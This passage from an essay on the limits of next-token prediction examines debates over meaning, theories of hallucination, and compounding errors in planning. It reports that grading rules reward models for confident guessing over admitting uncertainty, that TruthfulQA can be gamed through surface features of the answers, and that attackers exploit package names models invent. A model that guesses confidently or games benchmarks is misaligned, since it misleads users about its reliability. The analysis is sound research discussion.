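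Researchers disagreed about this conclusion from the start. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites a 2022 survey of specialists in language processing, in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

### Meaning in the relations among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill reject Bender and Koller's definition of meaning. They think it assumes that words get their meaning from the things they refer to, and they offer counterexamples. "Justice" is meaningful but refers to no object, and "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine can exist. The meaning of "treaty" is not tied to a physical document, since a treaty stays in force if someone burns the paper.

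Piantadosi and Hill's best example is the postage stamp. Most people picture a small piece of printed paper, but a country could issue stamps made of clear glass, stamps bigger than a house for very large packages, or stamps that exist only online. People recognize these as stamps even though nobody has considered all the possibilities in advance. According to Piantadosi and Hill, this is because people know roughly what a stamp is for: you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. The concept gets most of its content from its relations to payment, letters and delivery, which philosophers call its conceptual role. Similarly, most people who know that force equals mass times acceleration could not say what force or mass ultimately is, but the equation still means something to them.

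Text contains a great deal of information about how concepts relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill say that a model has part of the concept of a stamp once it has learned that people stick stamps on letters to have them delivered. They conclude that researchers cannot tell what a model means from its training objective or its data, and have to examine how its internal states relate to each other. A later section describes experiments that do this.

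Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant for others. The octopus lacks part of the concept of a coconut, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people once lacked part of the concept of water because they did not know that it was H₂O, but the word "water" still had meaning.

The examples of "justice" and treaties weaken Bender and Koller's argument less than Piantadosi and Hill suggest, because Bender and Koller define meaning by intents and explicitly allow intents about abstract things. The stamp example is harder for them to answer because it shows that text can convey much of what people know about a physical object.

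Critics answer that relations among words are not enough. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that theories of conceptual role traditionally require a system to respond to how concepts combine and what follows from them, not just to know which words are similar. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that even inference-based theories of meaning require some interaction with the world to give the inferences content.

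The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but is a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people on both make the same statements about "water" and draw the same inferences. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The relations among the words are the same on both planets, so something else must determine what the words refer to.

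Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, since they claim only that models have part of human meaning. This is weaker than claiming that "language models understand", but it still contradicts Bender and Koller, who say models learn a "reflection" of meaning, not meaning itself.

### Borrowing reference from a community

Cases like Twin Earth led philosophers to externalism, the view that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words refer to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this view to defend language models.

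They imagine a student, Luke, who reads a single sentence about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts a friend, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He has said something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of someone else. If ants crawling through sand happened to trace out the same sentence, they would not have said anything about anyone.

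Luke cannot recognize Peano and knows no true facts about his work, so knowledge and experience cannot explain the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen's explanation is that Luke picked up the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano himself. In the same way, people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms when they say "elm". A language model gets the name from the same community, through its writing. The model's input consists of strings that people have used to refer to things, and this history may be enough for its "Peano" to refer to Peano.

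This conclusion is compatible with much of what Bender and Koller say, as Mandelkern and Linzen acknowledge in a footnote. Bender and Koller ask whether a model can learn the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words stand in that relation, whether or not the model understands it. The octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts even though the octopus would not recognize one. However, reference in this sense requires so little that it would not help A build a better catapult.

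Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that models achieve even this much. They cite Saul Kripke, one of the founders of externalism, who held that people borrow a name's reference only if they intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

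Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that ordinary words require intentions as well. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a small flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." It is really a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat. They think most people would still judge that Sita said something false, because she meant the animal. If a language model produced the sentence without intending either kind of bat, there would be no fact about what it had said.

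Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the objection and replied that any intention needed for reference must be very undemanding, since small children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities. They left open whether a language model can have such an intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that meaning cannot be learned from text alone, but two of their reasons are weak. First, they say that a model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. That is true when the word enters the network, but later layers adjust the numbers based on the surrounding text, so "bat" is encoded differently after a paragraph about caves than after one about cricket. Second, they say that models train to predict tokens "from start to finish", even when people give feedback. RLHF, however, rewards whole answers for a predicted human preference.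 Neither correction proves that models have intentions. A system could learn to produce answers that people like without intending to refer to anything, and philosophers disagree about what an intention requires.

### How much text reveals about meaning

Other critics of the argument accept that meaning connects language to something else and ask how much of that connection a learner can recover from text. Bender and Koller's Java example is open to this reply because programmers write unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right output for a given input, and GitHub hosts many of them. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but say that its developers would have to equip it to identify and interpret them.

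Michael doubts that a language model would need anything extra to learn to execute code. If the code so far ends in `assertEquals(f(x),`, the next thing in the file is usually the value of `f(x)`. To get a low loss on that token, a model has to work out what the function returns, so predicting the text includes running the program.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) formalized this argument in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They consider a learner that can check whether any two expressions have the same value in a given context, which is more help than real text provides. They then examine whether it can learn to represent expressions so that it can tell which are equal without checking again.

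Meaning can be learned from text alone if every expression has the same value wherever it appears. In simple arithmetic, for example, 2+6 is always 8. A learner can go through all possible strings in a fixed order until it finds the first one equal to 2+6, then use that string's position in the list as its code for the value. Every other expression equal to 8 gets the same code.

The method can fail when values depend on context. In one of their examples, the function leq() returns True if a number n is less than a secret number M, which may be infinite. Each program states a value of n, and M is the same in all of them. If the learner asks whether leq() equals True for various values of n up to 1,000 and the answer is always yes, M could be infinite or it could be 1,001. No finite set of questions can rule out every finite value of M, so no learner can be certain of getting every future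 case right.

Merrill and colleagues take this to support Bender and Koller, but the support is limited. Someone who could run the program, but only for finitely many values of n, would face the same difficulty, so it does not come from having only text. The proof also requires perfect accuracy over infinitely many cases. If n could never exceed a million, as a footnote in effect allows, about 20 well-chosen questions would determine M closely enough.

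Experiments on small artificial languages show a similar pattern. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, 2022) trained a GPT-2-style model on pairs of logical formulas with the same truth value. A simple classifier using the model's internal states could tell with at least 98.8% accuracy whether two new formulas were equivalent. Accuracy fell to about 80% when a symbol's value depended on its surroundings.

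Ordinary text rarely states that two expressions are equal, but it contains subtler clues. A sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that a perfect model of text would reveal which sentences entail which, given certain assumptions about the people who wrote it. In the simplest version, writers pick at random from all the sentences they believe to be true. Then x entails y exactly when

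P(x followed by y) = P(x followed by x)

Suppose that the only available sentences are "I have two cats", "I have a cat" and "I have an orange cat", and that half of the people with two cats have an orange one. After "I have two cats", the next sentence is "I have a cat" 43% of the time, "I have two cats" again 43% of the time, and "I have an orange cat" 13% of the time. These frequencies reflect a difference in meaning, because everyone with two cats can truthfully say that they have a cat, but only half can say that they have an orange one.

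People do not talk like this, so the paper also proves a version for writers who try to be informative and brief. Such writers avoid saying what already follows from their previous sentence, and the paper gives a more complicated equation for detecting this. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen estimate that counting sentences would require about as much text as GPT-3's training data for sentences of four words, and about ten million times as much for sentences of ten words. A model would therefore have to generalize well beyond the text it had seen.

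Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the more realistic test on language models, including Llama 2. The test identified entailment well above chance on standard collections of examples, but mostly with its direction reversed: the models gave entailed sentences higher probabilities, whereas the theory predicted that such sentences would be unusually rare. This is probably because people repeat themselves, sum up and explain. In samples of books, news and other writing, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed from the five before them, far more than if the writers had avoided redundancy.

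The result counts against that theory of how people write. But language models that predicted text better also tended to do better on the reversed test, which suggests that learning to predict text teaches them something about which statements follow from which.

Bender and Koller answer that entailment relates sentences to each other, while meaning must connect sentences to something else. Someone could know that "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat" without knowing which animals are cats.

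Michael offers a way to connect the two. Suppose the octopus has never seen a color but has learned from messages alone where every color word falls on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and vivid to dull. It climbs onto the beach, and A shows it what "light", "warm" and "vivid" look like. It can now use "lavender" correctly without having been shown lavender, so it must have learned much of the word's meaning underwater. Bender agreed in the conference chat that a "toe hold" in the world plus the structure of language could take a learner a long way. On this view the octopus still has a problem, but a much less severe one, because it may need only a small amount of contact with the world to make use of a great deal of text.

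### Images, tools and human feedback

Developers train many current models on images paired with text, a pairing that was missing from Bender and Koller's pile of photographs. Bender conceded in 2026 that such models may meet the 2020 definition of meaning in a thin way. The concession follows from the original paper, which says that adding other kinds of data could make meaning learnable, to the extent that the data represent people's communicative intents.

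"Thin" seems a fair description, because a captioned photograph can link "coconut" to the look of a coconut but does not show how heavy it is or what A wants to do with it. According to Bender's slides on the octopus, the learner needs access to the outside world to form and test guesses about people's intents. It could form guesses from a fixed collection of captioned photographs, but it could not test them.

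Bender and Koller object to training on text alone, and their objection would apply equally to any other objective that used only text. A developer can train an image-text model with the same cross-entropy loss as a text-only model, predicting each token of a caption from the image and the words so far. If that model learns some meaning, then next-token prediction does not itself prevent a model from learning meaning.

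Running code supplies the missing information most directly. When a model writes a program during reinforcement learning and a computer runs it against tests, the result depends on what the program does. Bender and Koller define meaning in Java as the relation between programs and their behavior, so by their own standard this is training on meaning. The model can also test a guess, see the result and try again. The result can reach the model as text or a score and still count, since Bender and Koller already accept unit tests, which are text, as partial grounding. But that makes it hard to call pretraining data purely form, because the web also contains program logs, measurements and millions of worked examples. Passing a coding test still teaches a model nothing about the smell of a coconut, and tools such as search engines mostly return more text.

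Human feedback comes closest to the communicative intents in the definition. A person who asks for something and then chooses between two answers reveals something about what they wanted. Bender and Koller mention dialogues labeled for success as a possible source of grounding, and the rankings used in RLHF are roughly that kind of data. But they are a poor substitute for conversation, because the rater may be judging a request that someone else wrote, the model usually learns from a prediction of the rater's choice, and a preference between two answers does not show what was wrong with the worse one. If raters had compared O's replies about the catapult, they might have taught it to ask A what had gone wrong with her first attempt, but they could also have taught it to send longer and more convincing compliments.

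## The argument that predicting text produces false statements

Language models make false statements whether or not they learn what words mean, and some critics blame the training objective. Prediction could lead to false statements in two ways. Web text contains mistakes, and a model that predicts the text well will repeat them. A model can also make up false statements even when all of its training text is true, because there are far more plausible sentences than true ones. Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a model a hallucination.

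### Copying common mistakes

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that is probable in the text the model trained on. GPT-3 produced one by predicting text well when it wrote that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Its answer of 14812 to 1241 times 123 (the correct answer is 152,643) was a different kind of error, because it had failed to learn multiplication rather than copied a popular belief. Better prediction should reduce errors in arithmetic but increase imitative falsehoods, so larger models should do worse on questions about popular misconceptions.

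To test this, Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracy theories. They tested the early questions on the largest GPT-3 model and discarded those it reliably got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. An answer was truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" counted as truthful. They scored informativeness separately.

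The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. It gave answers that were both true and informative on 21% of the questions, compared with 87% for the person. Larger models generally did worse, as predicted. For example, the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

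Lin and colleagues selected many of the questions because the largest GPT-3 model failed them, which could have biased the results against it. But the GPT-Neo/J models showed the same trend, and they had not filtered the questions against those models. Paraphrasing the questions changed the scores little. When the researchers edited one to three words of each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, which suggests that the trend came from the misconceptions the questions targeted and not from their style.

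The trend has since reversed. In January 2025 the benchmark's creators released a version with two answer choices, described in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Larger base models now seemed to do better than smaller ones, and the best model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) cites a similar pattern in base models, where reasoning and truthfulness trade off below a certain scale and improve together above it.

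Lin and colleagues had expected models that predict text better to reproduce misconceptions more faithfully. But such models can also learn which documents contain misconceptions. In the Canberra example, a model could give the right capital a higher probability after encyclopedic prose. Learning this distinction may be why the trend reversed, although the benchmark's questions and answers have been on the web since 2021 and may have entered the training data. Base models still scored well below chat models of similar general ability, so post-training probably accounts for much of the improvement.

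High scores on TruthfulQA are also hard to interpret. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that a simple decision tree could get 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The two-answer version was a response to this, but it has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues trained a classifier on six features of the answers' wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. It picked out true answers with 68.9% accuracy, again without the questions. According to the paper's project page, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This is natural in a test about myths, where the right answer is often "No", but it means that a model could do fairly well by preferring answers that sound like corrections.

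### Why true text still leads to errors

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A phone keyboard can usefully suggest "sandwich" after "tuna" to someone typing this sentence, but a model that composes such sentences from scratch will nearly always produce false ones, because very few combinations of person, food, place and day actually happened.

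Cross-entropy loss encourages a model to produce false statements. Suppose that documents mentioning a person's birthday always give a date, and that a model has no information about one particular person's birthday. Its best prediction is to spread its probability evenly over 365 dates, which gives a loss of 5.9 nats on the real date. A second model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the other 1% evenly over the dates has a loss of 10.5 nats. The first model therefore has the lower loss, although a date drawn from its predictions will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

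Aboulalaâ connects this to the direction in which training compares the model with the data. The loss averages over text that people wrote, so it severely penalizes a model for giving such text too little probability. A false sentence that nobody wrote is not included in the average. Making it probable raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less probability for real text.

### From classification to generation

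In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) state the problem as a theorem. They reason that a model that generated only valid statements could be used to tell valid statements from invalid ones. If telling them apart is hard, then generating only valid ones must be hard too.

In the Is-It-Valid problem, a classifier has to label a statement valid or invalid. A coin flip determines where the statement comes from. On heads, it comes from the distribution that produced the training text, which the theorem assumes is entirely true. On tails, it is a plausible error chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier by labeling a statement valid if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

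The theorem states that

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the probability that the language model generates an error;
- err_iiv is the probability that it gives the wrong label in the Is-It-Valid problem;
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors;
- δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it labels valid and the total probability that those statements have in the training distribution.

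The coin flip makes half of the test true text and half errors, so twice the classifier's error rate equals the share of true text it rejects plus the share of errors it accepts.

If the classifier accepts 10% of the errors, the model must give each of them a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Together, these errors make up more than 10% of what the model generates.

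Suppose the classifier also rejects 30% of the true text. By the definition of δ, rejected statements then make up 30% of the model's output, give or take δ. Few of these can be valid, because the model gives each rejected statement a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rejected valid statements have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be errors. The model's error rate is therefore about 40% minus the correction terms |V|/|E| and δ, where 40% is twice the classifier's error rate of 20%.

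The correction |V|/|E| is small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones. If the question is when someone's birthday is, one date is correct and 364 are incorrect. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, the ratio is 2/364, or about 0.5%.

The other correction, δ, tends to be small because training reduces the loss. If the model gives a total probability of 70% to the statements above the threshold, but they make up 80% of the real text, δ is 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities of those statements by about 1.7, then rescaling all probabilities to add up to 100%, would correct the mismatch and lower the loss by about 0.026 nats. Kalai and colleagues prove that δ equals the slope of the loss as this multiplier moves away from 1. If δ is not zero, some change in the multiplier therefore reduces the loss, and training will tend to make that adjustment if the network is flexible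 enough to represent such a simple change.

Calibration in this sense is a weak requirement. The model's total has to match the text's total at only one threshold, and even a model that gave every possible statement the same probability would meet the requirement. A small δ is therefore easy to achieve, even for a poor model, and is a reasonable assumption about a pretrained model.

### Birthdays that appear once

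Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to estimate an error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in a corpus concern people whose birthdays appear nowhere else in it, a base model should give a wrong date for at least about 20% of birthday questions.

The link between these two percentages comes from an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If any given statement in the corpus had arrived last, it would have concerned a new person only if that person's birthday appeared nowhere else. The share of birthdays that appear once therefore estimates how often the next statement will concern someone new. If the share is 20%, about 20% of future questions, drawn in the same way as the corpus, will be about people whose birthdays are not in the corpus. The model has only a 1 in 365 chance of guessing each of those birthdays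 correctly, and pretraining encourages it to guess, as the comparison of losses showed.

A model could memorize the birthdays that appeared once, so the errors fall on people whose birthdays never appeared. The 20% is a share of questions rather than people. Questions about Einstein are common and models rarely get them wrong, so the error rate for obscure people would be much higher than 20%.

The theorem also includes a correction for corpus size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% with a hundred million examples but below 8% with a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated learner can keep its error rate to about 20% with a hundred million examples, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

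The 20% figure is invented, but the example describes a real failure. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not assume that a model predicts one word at a time. By the chain rule, a model trained to match whole documents would have exactly the same objective and face the same bound. A critic can therefore cite the theorem against fitting a model to the distribution of text, but not against generating text from left to right.

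The theorem also does not imply that every language model must hallucinate. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question makes no errors. Neither does one that only repeats sentences from an error-free corpus, or a program that looks up answers in a database, does sums with a calculator and declines everything else. The first two model text very poorly, so their δ is large and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for them. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, since later training can move a model away from the distribution of text.

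The birthday example also does not cover many familiar hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala had already pointed out that there is no statistical reason for a model to err on facts that appear many times, such as the titles of books and articles. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and courts have fined lawyers for citing them. A model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. There is no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic either, because a model can learn the rules.

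In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds. It receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek's R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Kalai and colleagues account for such errors by noting that a poor classifier also has a high err_iiv, the rate at which it misclassifies valid and invalid statements. Their general bound covers errors about both birthdays and spelling because it explains generated errors in terms of misclassification, but the cause of the misclassification still has to be explained in each case.

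### Later bounds and rival explanations

Even if calibration leads to hallucination, giving up calibration is not enough to prevent it, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. They then assume that true statements are rare among possible ones and that, given the data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Under these assumptions, almost all of that probability goes to false statements, whether or not the model is calibrated.

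More data does not solve the problem either. Kalai and Vempala's bound became weaker as the corpus grew unless they made a further assumption, so a large enough corpus might still have eliminated hallucination. Das and Srivastava's bound does not depend on corpus size and does not need the extra assumption.

Their result depends heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. This is nearly right for strangers' birthdays, but wrong for a sum that appears in no document yet follows from the rules of addition, or for a conclusion that follows from two documents together. The framework also counts a statement as a fact only if it could have come from the source of the training text, so a true statement that no writer in that source would produce counts as a hallucination. The theorem applies well to facts a model has no means of working out, but much less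 to other facts.

A model could also avoid errors by saying less. A system that gave birthdays only for very famous people would be reliable but not very useful. Theorists study this trade-off between validity and breadth with a game. An opponent picks a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from a collection that the learner knows, and reveals its strings one at a time. After each string, the learner must produce a valid one that the opponent has not yet shown.

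*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes a 2024 proof by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan about a learner that sees strings from an unknown language, revealed by an opponent. They proved that if the language comes from a countable collection, the learner can eventually stop making errors, even though it may never identify the language. But their method could produce a vanishingly small fraction of the valid strings. Kleinberg and Fan Wei later found a method that always covers at least half of the language, which is the best possible guarantee because the opponent might reveal the other half first. Kalai and colleagues summarize a result by Alkis Kalavasis and others that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its data must either produce invalid strings or miss some valid ones.

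Panigrahi and colleagues study a learner that may keep making errors forever at a limited rate. For some collections of languages, this lets it succeed where an error-free learner cannot, while for others, no amount of error increases its breadth. These collections are uncountable, however, and the languages that computer programs can recognize form a countable collection. The practical relevance is therefore doubtful, especially since the game ignores how long the learner takes to stop making errors.

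Some researchers claim hallucination is inevitable for all language models. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, imagine a list of all possible models and a list of all possible questions. They define the right answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so every model gets at least one question wrong. They also use Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

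The list argument shows that no model can be right in every conceivable world. But its "right answers" are chosen only to contradict the models, and it gives no reason to think that facts about birthdays or chemistry are like that. A second theorem states that each model makes infinitely many errors, but the formula in its proof selects each model only once. A different formula would fix this. The argument from Turing concerns real questions, but it assumes that the model always answers yes or no. A model that may decline to answer can be incomplete without being wrong. Both arguments establish that no system can answer everything correctly, which is compatible with Kalai and colleagues' claim that a system can avoid hallucinating.

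Missing knowledge does not explain every error. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, gave models a short biography that fitted two similar scientists, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. For example, the biography could fit both Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the added fact that the physicist did not formulate special relativity would rule out Einstein. Across 2,925 questions and eight model configurations without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37% when the models had to answer with only a name. Many of the errors occurred even though the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

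A second test asked models about everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this type, the error rate was 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues designed the questions to mislead models, so these rates don't measure how often the models err in ordinary use.

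They attribute the failures to how often associations appear in pretraining text, such as that between short distances and walking. Their mathematical model supports this only weakly, because it assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion. The experiments are more persuasive, and they mean that supplying a model with more facts would not be enough. They are consistent with the birthday theorem, which gives a minimum error rate and does not rule out other causes.

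### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues' second claim is that hallucinations persist after post-training, which is supposed to remove them, because of the tests that developers use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 1 in 365 chance of being right about a birthday therefore gains a little, on average, by guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines, nine give no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth may give less credit for it than for a decent answer that contains a hallucination.

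They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is c, answering has an expected score of

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, for example, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points for an error, although the paper gives 2. If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. If the chance is 70%, its expected score is −0.2, so it should decline.

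To see how this could affect a leaderboard, suppose two models take a 100-question test. Both answer 60 questions correctly with high confidence. On each of the other 40, their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. One model guesses and gets 10 more right and 30 wrong, while the other outputs "I don't know" for all 40.

| Threshold t | Penalty per error | Score of the model that guesses | Score of the model that declines |
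|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | 70 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 62.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −20 | 60 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −200 | 60 |

The model that guesses scores higher under ordinary grading, even though it has made 30 false statements and the other model has made none. It should still score higher at a threshold of 0.2, because a 25% chance of being correct exceeds that threshold.

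Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, which the American SAT once used and several Indian entrance exams still use. Kalai and colleagues add that the instructions should state the confidence threshold for answering, so that a single model can adapt to different thresholds. They also say the rule should apply to the main benchmarks as well as to specialized hallucination tests, because otherwise a model that does well on a hallucination test will still score worse on all the others. Web search reduces how often a model has to guess, but when a search finds nothing, ordinary grading still rewards guessing.

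This argument moves part of the blame from the training objective to evaluation. Pretraining explains why a base model makes up birthdays, but not why a company releases a chatbot that still does so when it could have trained the chatbot further to decline to answer. If developers avoid that training because declining would lower their models' scores, then replacing next-token prediction would not solve the problem.

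It is uncertain how much of the blame for false statements belongs to grading rules rather than to predicting text. Kalai and colleagues show that guessing is the best strategy under common grading rules, but they do not test whether changing the rules would lead to models that hallucinate less. The incentive to guess may also be more direct than they suggest. In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks often uses the same all-or-nothing scoring as a training reward. In that case a training objective is at fault, though a different one from predicting text. They also see a difficulty for any remedy, because training a model to say "I don't know" can make it withhold answers it could have given correctly.

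Hu, Zhang and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of calibration, but they use the word in a different sense from Kalai and Vempala, so their description does not contradict the title of Kalai and Vempala's paper. A base model that assigns equal probability to 365 dates is calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, because its probabilities match what it could learn from the text. But when it outputs "March 7" without qualification, the answer will seem more confident to a reader than its chance of being right justifies. Post-training can address this mismatch by changing how the model's answers express uncertainty.

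### How often current models make things up

One widely used test already penalizes guessing. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Declan Jackson and colleagues at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks difficult factual questions on a range of professional subjects. Its main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer does not lower it. This is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' rule with a threshold of 50%.

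When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models scored only slightly above 0, so they were right barely more often than they were wrong. In spring 2026 the top score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to Artificial Analysis. By the autumn GPT-6 Astra had reached 44, and Claude Fable 5.2 has since reached 67. Subtracting a model's score from its percentage of right answers gives its percentage of wrong ones:

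| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or only partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1. It got more questions right and did not decline more often. When it did not answer correctly, it was still somewhat more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline, which is what Kalai and colleagues would expect of a model whose developers care about ordinary benchmarks. The questions are much harder than most of what people ask chatbots, so everyday error rates should be lower.

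Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's responses, excluding correct ones, that are wrong answers. In an autumn listing, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. The model is tiny by current standards, and it avoided errors by saying "I don't know" to almost every question it could not answer correctly. In November, Martindale (2026) reported in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* that Gemini 4 Carbon was the least likely of the leading models to hallucinate. It also has the lowest rate in the newest Artificial Analysis listing, but Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score. Which one is more trustworthy depends on how much a user minds a refusal compared with a mistake.

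Progress has been slower in some areas, including code. Models that write code sometimes tell the user to install a software package that does not exist, and an attacker can publish malicious code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models on about 40,000 prompts each. For each model, between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it mentioned did not exist. The lowest rate in a similar study from 2024 was also 3.6%, so the best result had not improved, although the five models did not include the strongest of 2026. The birthday theorem is unlikely to explain these errors, since the names of real packages usually appear many times on the web.

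The ranking of models in the package study also depends on the measure used. GPT-5.4-mini invented a larger share of the packages it mentioned than any other model tested, but it had the smallest share of responses containing an invented package, at 2.2%, mainly because it refused 32% of the prompts.

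## The argument that predicting one token at a time is bad training for planning

When a model makes an error early in a proof, it builds the rest of the proof on it, which doesn't happen with an isolated mistake like an invented birthday. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues that such errors make token-by-token generation unreliable for long answers. If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token answer contains at least one error about 87% of the time.

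### Errors that compound

Bachmann and Nagarajan put the argument as a formula. If the chance of a wrong token is ε at every step, the chance that an answer of L tokens is right throughout is about

(1 − ε)^L

For 200 tokens and a 1% error rate, this is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000.

The formula treats every token as equally risky, whatever came before it. In most text, a few tokens largely determine the others. If only five of the 200 tokens had a 1% risk and the rest had none, the answer would contain an error about 5% of the time. The formula also assumes only one correct answer. That is nearly true of a long multiplication, but an essay can make the same point in many ways.

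The most doubtful assumption is that the model can never recover from an error. If it noticed and fixed 95% of its errors, the risk of an uncorrected error would fall to 0.05% per token and about 10% for the whole answer. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention programs that check each step and backtrack, and methods in which a model criticizes its own draft. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to check and revise their work as they reason, and these models have produced mathematical proofs that would be very unlikely if uncorrected errors accumulated at 1% per token.

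Defenders of next-token prediction also appeal to the chain rule, since a perfect predictor could reproduce even text written by people who plan carefully. LeCun can answer that real predictors are imperfect. The dispute is then about how large the errors are and how often the model corrects them, which the chain rule doesn't determine.

Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic in LeCun's argument, but it concerns only errors made during generation, and they designed a puzzle to show that training itself can fail before generation begins. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) therefore overstate the case in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* when they write that Bachmann and Nagarajan refuted the argument.

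### A small graph, worked by hand

The puzzle uses a path-star graph, in which several separate arms lead away from one starting point. Here is one with three arms:

- 5 → 12 → 8 → 3
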